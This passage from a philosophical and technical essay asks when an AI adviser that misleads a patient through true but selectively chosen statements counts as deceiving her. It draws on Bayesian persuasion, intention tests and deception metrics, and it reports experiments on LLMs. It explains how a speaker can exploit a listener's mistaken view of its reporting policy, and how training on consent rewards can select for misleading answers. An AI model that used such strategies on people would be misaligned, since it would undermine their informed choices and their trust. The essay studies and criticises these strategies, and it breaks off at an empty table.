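which is where it began. This holds for every listener who updates by Bayes' rule and understands where the evidence comes from. If she expected the evidence to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit on the prosecutor. For any spread of credences that averages 0.3, some test produces it. The best spread for the prosecutor puts as many cases as possible at exactly 0.5 and the rest at 0. Since 0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6, no test can get more than 60% convicted.

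The prosecutor designed the test to change the judge's decisions as much as possible, but it doesn't make them any more accurate overall. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 700 innocent defendants. With the test, she rightly acquits 400 and rightly convicts 300, which also makes 700.

It is still hard to say that the prosecutor has deceived her. Her credence after a flag is 0.5, and half of the flagged defendants are guilty. When the test flags an innocent defendant, her credence moves away from the truth, from 0.3 to 0.5, but any imperfect evidence will sometimes do that. She already knows what the prosecutor is doing, so she holds no belief that she would give up if she found out. Someone who objects to his conduct needs some other complaint, perhaps that he chose a bad test when he could have chosen a good one.

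### When the listener is wrong about the reporting policy

If the prosecutor uses the same test and reports every result truthfully, but the judge wrongly thinks that the test never flags an innocent person, her credence in a flagged defendant's guilt goes to 1 instead of 0.5. She is then certain that 600 defendants are guilty, although 300 of them are innocent.

Her average credence is now 0.6, twice the true rate of guilt. No test could have raised the well-informed judge's average credence in this way. Both judges convict the same number of people here because each convicts at a credence of 0.5. If both required 0.9, as a criminal court might, the well-informed judge would convict nobody on this test, while the mistaken judge would still convict 600. The prosecutor could exploit the mistake further by using a test that flags everyone, and the mistaken judge would then convict all 1,000.

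Nothing that the prosecutor reported was false, and the judge reasoned correctly from what she believed. Her only mistake was about his reporting policy, the rule that fixes what a speaker would say in each state of the world. If $\pi(s \mid w)$ is the probability that the speaker says $s$ when the world is in state $w$, a rational listener updates by

$$P(w \mid s) \propto \pi(s \mid w)\,P(w)$$

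A true report misleads her if she puts the wrong $\pi$ into this formula and so arrives at a credence that the correct $\pi$ wouldn't support. Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that research on Bayesian persuasion concerns decision makers who understand how the information is generated. Without that assumption, honest reports of honest tests can leave a rational person certain of something false.

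The same account covers the other cases. The patient who asked about her surgeon assumed that the adviser would mention twenty years in the profession only if those years included relevant practice. The sellers assumed that a buyer with commercial plans wouldn't answer by talking about housing. Both assumptions would have been right if the speaker had been cooperative, but neither speaker was. Selective emphasis works in the same way. The adviser might compare a hospital with the national average on twenty measures and tell the patient only about the one on which the hospital does best. If she assumes that the adviser chose that measure for its importance, she'll overrate the hospital.

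Even a listener who takes every sentence literally is assuming something about the speaker. The simple listener in Sumers and colleagues' model ruled out the states in which a sentence would be false and left the relative odds of the others unchanged. This update is correct only if the speaker is equally likely to say the sentence in every state where it is true. A speaker who chooses among true sentences for their effect is more likely to say it in some of those states than in others, so a listener who updates this way is wrong about how the speaker chooses what to say.

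The account doesn't settle who is to blame for the mistake. A patient who thinks all doctors exaggerate might hear her doctor truthfully say that 90% survive and conclude that the real figure is about 80%. Her belief is false because she is wrong about how her doctor reports figures, but the doctor has done nothing dishonest. A speaker who creates or exploits such a mistake seems different from one whose listener happens to make it, and whether that difference lies in the speaker's intention is a further question.

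### When silence counts against the speaker

Listeners can protect themselves by being suspicious of what a speaker leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how effective this can be, using models in which a speaker knows the facts and can prove them or keep quiet, but can't lie.

Suppose four hospitals have survival rates of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and each can publish its rate at no cost. A patient who hears nothing from a hospital might assume its rate is the average, 87.5%. The hospitals at 90% and 95% would then look better if they published. Once patients expect this, they'll assume a silent hospital is at 80% or 85%, an average of 82.5%. So the hospital at 85% publishes too, and patients can work out that the one still silent is at 80%. They learn all four rates without a rule forcing disclosure.

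This depends on the patient knowing that the hospital has the figure, could easily prove it, and wants to look good. If some hospitals never measured their survival rates, silence might mean only that a hospital had nothing to publish, and the patient couldn't tell such a hospital from one that was hiding a bad figure.

An AI adviser meets these conditions poorly. It may know thousands of things that bear on the operation, and the patient can't be suspicious when it omits a fact she has never heard of. She also may not know which choice it is steering her toward. Silence about complications is a bad sign if the adviser is steering her toward consent, but not if it is steering her toward refusal, because then it would have mentioned any complications it could. Galperti (2015) studied persuaders who understand the world more richly than their audience. Such a persuader can hide a possibility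 the audience has never considered, or surprise them with it, and Bayes' rule doesn't describe how they respond to the surprise.

### Listeners whose mistakes the speaker can predict

The judge in these examples always reasons perfectly, but real people make mistakes, and a speaker who knows which mistakes a listener makes can plan for them. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the theory to such listeners. It applies a function to the credence that Bayes' rule would give, distorting it to match the listener's bias. For many of the biases that psychologists have proposed, this is enough to work out the speaker's best strategy.

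The prosecutor's example shows what a speaker gains from knowing a listener's bias. A judge who gives new evidence too little weight might move only halfway from 0.3 to the correct credence. A flag from the original test then brings her to 0.4 and she acquits, so a prosecutor who thinks she is rational gets no convictions. A prosecutor who knows her bias will choose a stricter test that flags only about 18% of the innocent. A flag from this test would bring a rational judge to 0.7, so it brings the biased judge to 0.5, and she convicts 43% of defendants.

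A judge with the opposite weakness ignores the base rate. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but she reasons as if guilt and innocence had been equally likely to begin with. The prosecutor can then flag everyone. This makes his test worthless as evidence, but when she hears "flagged", she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. The table gives the results for these judges and some others.

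| Judge | Convicted, using the original test | Convicted, using the best test for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rational and well informed | 60% | 60% |
| Thinks the test never flags the innocent | 60% | 100% |
| Ignores the base rate | 60% | 100% |
| Moves only halfway | 0% | 43% |
| Never changes her mind | 0% | 0% |

De Clippel and Zhang stress that people who reason badly aren't always easier to persuade. The prosecutor gets everything he wants from a gullible judge but nothing from a stubborn one. In their analysis of a firm selling a product, a customer biased against the product can even end up better off on average. In the prosecutor example, though, knowing which judge he faces never hurts the prosecutor and often helps him a great deal.

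Small errors in a listener model can also make persuasion fail. The prosecutor's best test for a rational judge makes her just confident enough to convict, so it fails completely if she demands slightly more confidence than he expected. Robertson studied a judge who dreads convicting the innocent more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain by persuading her, but only if he doesn't underestimate that dread. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) concerns a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If the true rate were 25% instead of 30%, a flag from the original test would raise a rational judge's estimated probability of guilt only to about 0.44, and she would acquit everyone.

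These are simple models with two verdicts and a single report. A participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of the theory, doubted that anyone could list the possible states of the world for most real questions. Conversations also take several turns, and *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how a speaker's prospects change over time when the listener has biases. An actual adviser could learn by trial and error which sentences persuade which people, and it wouldn't solve equations to do so. Systems that select replies by predicted effect already do this crudely.

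The same knowledge can also help the listener. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, a doctor who wants what is best for his patient knows that she underreacts to bad news, and he has to decide which tests to run so that she will agree to surgery when she needs it. If he ignored her bias, he might present the evidence accurately and still leave her with a belief it doesn't support. A speaker who cares what the patient believes therefore has a reason to consult a model of the listener, though if he overstates the bad news, he tells her something false.

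### The patient's guess about the adviser

The patient who hears "90% survive" may take the wording as a sign that the adviser thinks the odds are good for an operation of this kind. If the adviser does choose its words that way, she has learned something true. But if it uses whichever wording gets the most acceptances, it would have said "90% survive" whatever it thought of the odds, so the wording is no evidence that they are good. She is then in the same position as the judge who misunderstood the test. She knows the death rate but is wrong about what the adviser's choice of wording means.

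This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 82% and 56%. The word "die" may frighten people even if they infer nothing about the speaker. A hospital could try to separate the two effects by telling some patients how the adviser picks its words. If the gap shrank among those patients, at least part of it probably came from a wrong guess about the reporting policy. Any remaining gap would need a different explanation, and any complaint about the adviser's using it would need different grounds. The experiment would be imperfect because some patients might resent the attempt to persuade them and overcorrect by refusing a good operation.

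Patients will find it hard to correct such a guess by themselves. The mistaken judge sees many defendants and will eventually notice that the test flags 60% of them when she expected 30%, but the patient decides about this operation only once. She could ask other patients what the adviser told them, which would soon reveal the habits of a doctor who says the same thing to everyone. But an adviser with a detailed listener model may have told each of them something different, all of it true, so comparing two or three conversations might not show her the adviser's rule.

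## Is it deception if the false belief was foreseen but not aimed at?

Suppose the patient asks two AI advisers about the surgeon's experience. Both answer, "She has been a surgeon for twenty years", and predict that the patient will wrongly conclude that the surgeon has done this operation many times. The consent-seeking adviser wants the patient to believe this because patients who do are more likely to agree to the operation. The script-following adviser reads out whatever line the hospital's directory gives for each surgeon, and would do so even if patients concluded nothing from it.

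The patient ends up with the same false belief either way. Philosophers disagree about whether the script-following adviser has deceived her. That question seldom comes up with human speakers, who don't foresee most of the misunderstandings they cause, but it would come up constantly with an AI system that foresees most of the ones it causes.

### Definitions that require intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson and James Mahon keep the word "intentionally" but change other parts of the definition.

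Carson's version covers deceivers who have no opinion about the facts. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's version, he has deceived her, because he got her to believe something false that he didn't believe himself. This would matter for an AI system that makes a claim without any view on whether it is true.

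Mahon's version of the definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief by producing evidence for it. If Andrew makes Ben believe there are vampires in England by operating on his brain, or by giving him a book someone else wrote, he hasn't deceived Ben. He has if he wrote the book himself for that purpose. This leaves a large gap for a system with a listener model. It could search existing leaflets for the one most likely to mislead this patient and hand it to her, and this definition wouldn't count that as deception.

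Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a much broader view in their 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive". They held that people can deceive unintentionally. They also counted it as deception to cause someone to lose a true belief, to prevent them from gaining one, or to allow any of these things to happen. On their view, if you throw out the newspaper, even by accident, before your wife has read about a distant earthquake, you have deceived her. Few people would use the word that way, which is a good reason to want a condition that rules out accidents.

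The consent-seeking adviser deceives the patient under all these definitions. The script-following adviser deceives her under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, but seems only to mislead her under Carson's and Mahon's. The verdict under those two is uncertain because it depends on whether someone who acts while certain of an effect can avoid intending it.

### Effects that the speaker is sure of

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal distinction between direct intent, which covers only the results a person wants, and indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of getting them. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but he intends their deaths indirectly, which is enough for murder.

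Philosophers dispute whether deception works in the same way. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, argued that many lies that seem to involve no intention to deceive involve an indirect or "oblique" one. A reply, *Lying and oblique intention* (2024), rejects both his reading of the cases and the notion of oblique intention. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a work of logic, argues that someone can intend one thing without intending another, even if they know that the two always occur together. Someone who accepts this can say that the script-following adviser intends to read out the directory line but not to mislead the patient, even if the line is certain to mislead her.

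Counting oblique intention as intention would change little for human speakers, because they are seldom certain that a particular listener will misunderstand them. But a system with a very good model of its listener would foresee nearly every misunderstanding it caused, so nearly all of them would count as intended.

If every foreseen false belief counted as deception, a system that addresses many people at once would find deception almost impossible to avoid. Suppose an AI adviser writes a leaflet for 1,000 patients, and even the clearest sentence about the risks gives 1% of readers some false belief. About ten readers will misunderstand it, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. A human doctor could guess that somebody would misread her leaflet, but the AI adviser knows which patients will misread it and what each of them will think. It could change the wording, but the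 new wording would mislead other people. If it published nothing, the patients would keep any false beliefs they already had.

The problem is less severe in a private conversation, where the adviser needs a sentence that works for only one person and can correct her if she misunderstands. The script-following adviser could add that the surgeon has done this operation twice. Its behaviour seems wrong largely because it could so easily have prevented the false belief, and a definition based only on its aims leaves this out.

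Such a definition can also be abused. Suppose the hospital notices that patients consent more often when they hear how long a surgeon has practised, so it keeps that line in the directory and leaves out the number of operations. The adviser still aims only to read the directory. The hospital profits from false beliefs that the adviser can foresee but doesn't aim at. Here we could blame the hospital, but a training process could have the same effect without anyone there noticing.

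### Replacing intention with function

Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intention but still exclude accidents. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) argues that something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. He developed this view partly to explain self-deception. Suppose Maria deceives herself about her husband's affair by explaining away his password-protected phone and his flirting. The traditional definition would require her to deliberately make herself believe something she already thought was false, while somehow hiding the plan from herself. But she can explain away the evidence without any such plan.

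Animals give the view its clearest support. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another kind of firefly and eat the males that respond. The female presumably has no intentions about what the males believe, but she doesn't mislead them by accident. The behaviour has lasted because misleading males brings her food. On one common theory, a behaviour's function is whatever it did in the past that caused it to persist or spread.

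Under this theory, an AI system's training history matters. Suppose developers reward an adviser whenever a patient consents. The adviser tries many answers, and "twenty years" survives because patients who draw the wrong conclusion from it consent more often. The answer then has the function of misleading, even if the adviser has nothing we could call an intention to mislead. If the answer survived only because the developers rewarded short answers, misleading patients would be a side effect rather than its function.

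So the functional view also separates aims from side effects, but it draws the line in a better place. On this view, a false belief is not a side effect if it helped an answer earn its reward, and these are the false beliefs a system has most reason to produce. The drawback is that applying the view requires finding out why an answer survived training. Training adjusts a system's behaviour as a whole, so it may be very hard to tell what any single habit contributed to the reward.

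*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly assesses intent in the design, counting an outcome as intentional if the developers built the algorithm as they did in order to cause it. This test works for a program designed to bluff at cards, but less well for an adviser whose developers wanted only satisfied patients and never thought about how it would satisfy them.

### A test for intention

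None of this helps much unless we can tell what a system intends. Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that the people who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues (2024) consider only the intention *with which* someone acts, as when you open a window with the intention of cooling the room.

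A decision can be drawn as a diagram in which squares are decisions, circles are events the agent doesn't directly choose, and diamonds are the agent's utility, the quantity it is trying to maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and to the destruction of the car, but only the payment has an arrow to his utility.

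To find out whether Bob intended an outcome, we ask whether he would still have reason to light the fire if that outcome were certain to happen anyway. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still burn the garage if the car were sure to be destroyed regardless. The test also covers the steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

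More formally, suppose an agent follows a policy $\pi$ and could have followed another, $\hat{\pi}$. Let $U$ be its utility and $O$ the outcome in question. In the simplest case, the agent intends $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{O \leftarrow \pi}\big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if $O$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$. When the right side is at least as large, securing $O$ was reason enough to choose $\pi$.

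Often no single outcome is reason enough to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. The full definition therefore lets us fix several outcomes together, but they must be the smallest set that makes the alternative as good as giving. This counts all three outcomes as intended, but not the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

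The test gives different results for the two advisers. Suppose the patient is 80% likely to consent if she hears "twenty years" and 50% likely if she hears "She has done this operation twice", and the difference comes entirely from her belief about the surgeon's practice. The consent-seeking adviser scores 1 if she consents, so it expects 0.8 from the first answer and 0.5 from the second. If she were sure to believe the surgeon was well practised whichever answer she heard, the adviser would also expect 0.8 from the second. It therefore intends the false belief.

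The script-following adviser scores 1 for reading out the directory line and 0 for saying anything else. Holding the patient's belief fixed would not raise the second answer's score, so this adviser doesn't intend the false belief, although it predicts the belief just as confidently.

### A formal definition of deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the 2023 paper by Ward, Toni and colleagues, used an earlier version of this idea to define deception. Its setting is a structural causal game, which is a diagram of the same kind with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition as three conditions. A speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition if

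1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Because this definition refers only to behaviour, researchers can apply it without knowing what goes on inside a system.

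Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a signaller and an attacker. The signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller must defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller gains 2 if it isn't attacked, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

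The signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the attacker's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 if it defends, but if it honestly retreats, it is attacked and scores 1. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3, so when it defends, it intends to prevent the attack. The attacker then behaves just as it would if it had seen that the weak signaller was strong, so it has a false belief on the behavioural definition.

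The weak signaller can see that it is weak, but it defends whether it is weak or strong, so its behaviour doesn't reveal any belief about its strength. It still meets the last condition, which requires only that it not believe that it is strong. Carson's verdict on Michael and the bridge rests on the same requirement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns researchers against crediting AI systems with mental states too readily, sets a higher standard, that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else.

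### Intending the decision but not the belief

Under this definition, the speaker must intend the listener's decision but need not intend the false belief. The consent-seeking adviser therefore deceives the patient even if her false belief wasn't part of its plan. Suppose she has believed all along that the surgeon does this operation every week, and she would refuse if she knew the truth. The adviser knows this, but gets her consent just by telling her, truthfully, that 90% of patients survive. This meets all three conditions because the adviser intentionally caused her decision, her false belief affected it, and the adviser doesn't share that belief.

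This is a sensible way to treat useful by-products. A system that sets out to get a decision can't excuse itself by saying it never aimed at the false belief behind that decision. But "deceives" seems too strong here, since the adviser did nothing to produce the belief. It seems instead to have taken advantage of someone's mistake.

The definition also covers a speaker whose listener has made no mistake. The attacker in the game knows that the signaller always defends and correctly believes there is a 90% chance that the signaller is strong, so it holds back. Under the definition, this credence counts as a false belief whenever the signaller is weak. Likewise, the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would deceive the judge about every innocent defendant she convicts, even though she knows how his test works. It is more natural to say that the judge took a known risk and was sometimes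 wrong.

In other cases the definition leaves out what most people would call deception. The doctor in Saul's example wants the dying woman to believe that her son is alive, but he isn't trying to influence any decision, so the first condition fails. Her belief may not count as a belief at all if learning the truth wouldn't change what she does. An AI companion that told people comforting falsehoods and wanted nothing from them might fall outside the definition in the same way.

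The script-following adviser also falls outside this definition, because it isn't trying to influence whether the patient consents. It intends neither the patient's false belief nor the patient's decision, so it makes no difference which of the two the definition requires it to intend.

### Trying the definitions on real systems

A behavioural definition of deception has the advantage that a computer can check whether it is met. Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers on two small games using two methods meant to prevent deception. One method removes the signaller's influence on the other player during training, so that the signaller never learns to exploit it. The other, called shielding, starts from an honest policy and replaces it with a higher-scoring one only if the new policy is non-deceptive, by the definition, in every possible situation.

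In the attack game, the signaller learned the deceptive policy when neither method was used, and was honest with either one. In the other game, one player knows a number from 0 to 2 and the other must bet on it. The informed player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With shielding, the informed player always reported the number truthfully, but with its influence removed it learned nothing, because it could score only by affecting the bet.

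This result is a reason not to forbid a system from aiming at any effect on its listeners, because that would also rule out teaching them. But both games were so simple that a person could work out the best policies by hand. Shielding worked by checking every possible situation, which would be infeasible for a conversation with a patient.

Ward and colleagues applied their 2024 test to GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether its reply changed. When a user said that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

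In another test, researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. These exchanges were illustrative and don't show how reliably the test works.

One exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped translating once he would know how to make C-4 anyway. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

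Testing the two advisers this way would raise the same problem. To hold the patient's belief fixed, a tester might tell the script-following adviser that the patient already thinks the surgeon has done many of these operations. A well-trained adviser might then notice her mistake and correct it. This change in its answer would make it appear to have intended the false belief, when the tester had only drawn its attention to that belief.

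### Does a planner merely foresee anything?

The script-following adviser is a convenient example because its goal is so narrow. A more capable adviser might predict the whole outcome of each sentence it could say, including what the patient will believe, feel and choose, then score the outcomes and say the sentence whose outcome scores highest. Such a planner may seem to intend everything it predicts, because it compared complete futures and the one it picked included the patient's false belief.

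The best reply is that the planner chose that future for some of its features and not others. Under Ward and colleagues' test, an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. If the score doesn't depend on the patient's beliefs, either directly or through their effects on something else it measures, the planner foresees those beliefs but doesn't intend them.

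Even an effect that does change the score may not be an intended one. Suppose a planner scores 10 if the patient consents and loses 1 if she ends up with a false belief. With the same chances as before, "twenty years" is worth 8 − 1 = 7, and the answer that mentions two operations is worth 5. What the planner intends depends on why "twenty years" makes her more likely to consent:

| Why "twenty years" gets more consent | Value of the honest answer if she held the false belief anyway | Is the false belief intended? |
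|---|---|---|
| She thinks the surgeon has done many of these operations | 8 − 1 = 7 | Yes |
| She likes older surgeons, however many of these operations they have done | 5 − 1 = 4 | No |

The planner can therefore intend a false belief even if it scores that belief negatively, just as someone can intend to have a painful injection. It can also foresee an effect without intending it, even though it scores complete outcomes.

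A different worry is that a planner has no intentions at all. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a well-known definition of intention as "choice with commitment". People who intend something look for ways to achieve it, rule out plans that conflict with it, and track whether they are succeeding. A planner that recalculates from scratch at every turn isn't committed to anything. If it therefore had no intentions, it could never deceive anyone on Carson's or Mahon's definition, which would be absurd.

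But the planner may behave as though it were committed. If its plan depends on the patient believing that the surgeon is well practised, and she doesn't conclude this, the planner will probably give another misleading sentence the highest score. The script-following adviser won't try again. A system's behaviour after a failed attempt is therefore useful evidence of what it was aiming at, and people can observe it without guaranteeing any outcome in advance.

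The line between aims and side effects is harder to draw when the listener model is very detailed. To decide which row of the table applies, we have to separate the patient's belief about the surgeon's practice from her liking for older surgeons. But she may just feel that she is in good hands, and the model may represent this as a single state that is part belief and part feeling. There may then be no way to change one part while holding the other fixed, and the test's result would depend on how we chose to divide that state.

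Even where the distinction between aiming at a false belief and merely foreseeing it is clear, it is a weak excuse for the planner. A person can say she hardly considered how her words would sound, but a planner with a good listener model has predicted any false belief that each sentence it compared would cause. The belief may count as a side effect only because the designers left the patient's beliefs out of the score. They could turn every false belief into a side effect this way without making the adviser more honest.

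The law can also hold people responsible regardless of what they were aiming at. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), some lawyers would judge AI systems by the standard of negligence, which compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. A reasonable person who knew that the patient was about to misjudge her surgeon would add the one short sentence that could prevent it. The script-following adviser fails that standard, whether or not we call what it did deception.

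## Can deception be defined by what happens to the listener?

The patient who hears "She has been a surgeon for twenty years" forms the same false belief whether the adviser wanted her consent or was only reading from a directory. A definition based on effects would treat the two advisers alike. Researchers using it would also not have to find out what an AI system intends, or whether it intends anything. But most statements make some of a listener's beliefs more accurate and others less accurate, so the definition has to say which effects count.

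### Signals that pay the sender

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory of signalling that would cover even bacteria. In 2010 he defined a misleading signal as one that lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. On his account, a misleading signal is deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis discuss this definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

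Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's definition counts too many signals as misleading. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth. Lifting the cup lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.5.

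The requirement that the sender benefit is meant to exclude accidents, much as function does in Krstić's account. Skyrms compared the sender's payoff with what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender gets 4 by misleading the receiver and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but it could get 12 by sending a signal that conveys nothing. Senders would tend to abandon the misleading signal over time, so sending it looks more like a mistake than deception.

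Under Fallis and Lewis's correction, the *Photuris* firefly's imitated mating signal no longer deceives males that have adapted to the imitators, an awkward result that the two philosophers accept. The signal correctly indicates to such a male that either a mate or a predator is nearby, without changing the odds between the two, so his probabilities become more accurate. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis use a new account of what signals mean to argue that mimicry does mislead. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds a different problem with theories like Skyrms's, which count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

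The survey *AI Deception* adapts this approach to AI, but compares the listener's belief with the system's belief instead of with the facts. To apply this version, researchers would need to know what the system believes and what counts as a benefit to it, which brings back much of the difficulty they were trying to avoid.

### The reasonable consumer

Consumer law has long used a test that needs neither. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone. Both advisers would probably fail this test, because a reasonable patient who asks about experience with an operation will take "twenty years" as an answer, and the answer matters to her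 decision.

The word "reasonable" protects sellers from liability for eccentric readings. The Commission's own example was that a few people might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and a baker isn't liable for their mistake. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and when a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the Commission asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. An AI adviser that writes a different message for each patient is targeting a group of one, so by the same reasoning it could hardly defend itself by saying that the average patient would have understood.

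### What the listener would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares the listener's beliefs with those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her further from the beliefs she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her further from the choice she would endorse. For example, if a patient starts with a credence of 0.5 and would settle on 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions, a statement that raises her credence to 0.95 is deceptive, because it leaves her 0.25 away instead of 0.2.

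Tarsney chose not to use the truth, or what the evidence supports, as the standard because a system that aimed at justified beliefs might hide a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to them. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are justified, and he doesn't want AI developers or regulators to do that for everyone else. His definition therefore doesn't require the listener to reason well, even under semi-ideal conditions.

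This creates a problem. Suppose a patient would still believe, after reading everything and thinking it over, that the operation kills half the people who have it. Telling her the true survival rate then counts as deceptive if it moves her away from that belief. Private information causes another problem. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. If the hospital doesn't publish how often each surgeon has done the operation, a patient in semi-ideal conditions might still think that her surgeon is well practised, and saying "twenty years" would not count as deceptive.

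### Scoring a conversation

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, proposed a numerical measure. They compare how well the listener does after hearing the speaker with how well she would have done by acting on her prior beliefs:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_L \mid \text{prior beliefs}\big]-\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_L \mid \text{beliefs after hearing the speaker}\big]$$

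Here $r_L$ is the listener's reward at each step, which can be the quality of her decisions, the accuracy of her beliefs or a mixture of the two. If $D$ is positive, she would have been better off without the conversation, and the speaker counts as deceptive.

To see which version fits ordinary judgement, they asked 50 people to each rate how deceptive 30 short exchanges were. The table shows how each measure correlates with those ratings.

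| Situation | Quality of decisions | Accuracy of beliefs | Both | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the listener's beliefs more closely than they followed her decisions in all three situations. The combined measure did best, but its weights came from a regression, which gives it an advantage over either part alone.

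Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used beliefs alone. They list the facts that matter, such as whether a house has a garage, and measure how much further from those facts the listener is at the end of the conversation:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i |\phi_i-b_i^{\text{end}}|-\sum_i|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{start}}|\Big)$$

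Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, $b_i$ is the listener's belief about that fact, and $n$ is the number of times the deceiver spoke. The formula was applied to conversations about a house viewing, nutrition, a charity donation and how to divide some objects. Language models played both speaker and listener, and a language model also estimated what the listener believed.

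Twenty people rated 60 of these conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this score. The correlation was 0.61 for a count of false statements and 0.74 for a measure of how far beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it. Sixty conversations are too few to put much weight on the gap between 0.79 and 0.74.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to sell house viewings while keeping its deception score low. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant sacrifice in performance, though the reward for the sales task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, since a much larger Llama model scored 0.75 with that instruction.

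The 77.6% reduction in deception is hard to interpret because it depends on where zero is on the scale. $M$ is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If the researchers stretched the original range to fit, a score of 0.5 would mean the listener ended up as far from the truth as she began, and 0.11 would mean she had learned a good deal. The training still clearly changed what the simulated listener believed.

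### One sentence, two verdicts

A small example shows how much these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the sentence. The patient has a credence of 0.5 in "most patients survive", which is true, and 0.5 in "complications are rare", which is false. If we call these credences $c_1$ and $c_2$, her total squared error is

$$E=(1-c_1)^2+c_2^2=0.25+0.25=0.50$$

The adviser says "90% survive", which raises $c_1$ to 0.95. The listener may also take this as a sign that the operation is safe in other ways, which would raise $c_2$.

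| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
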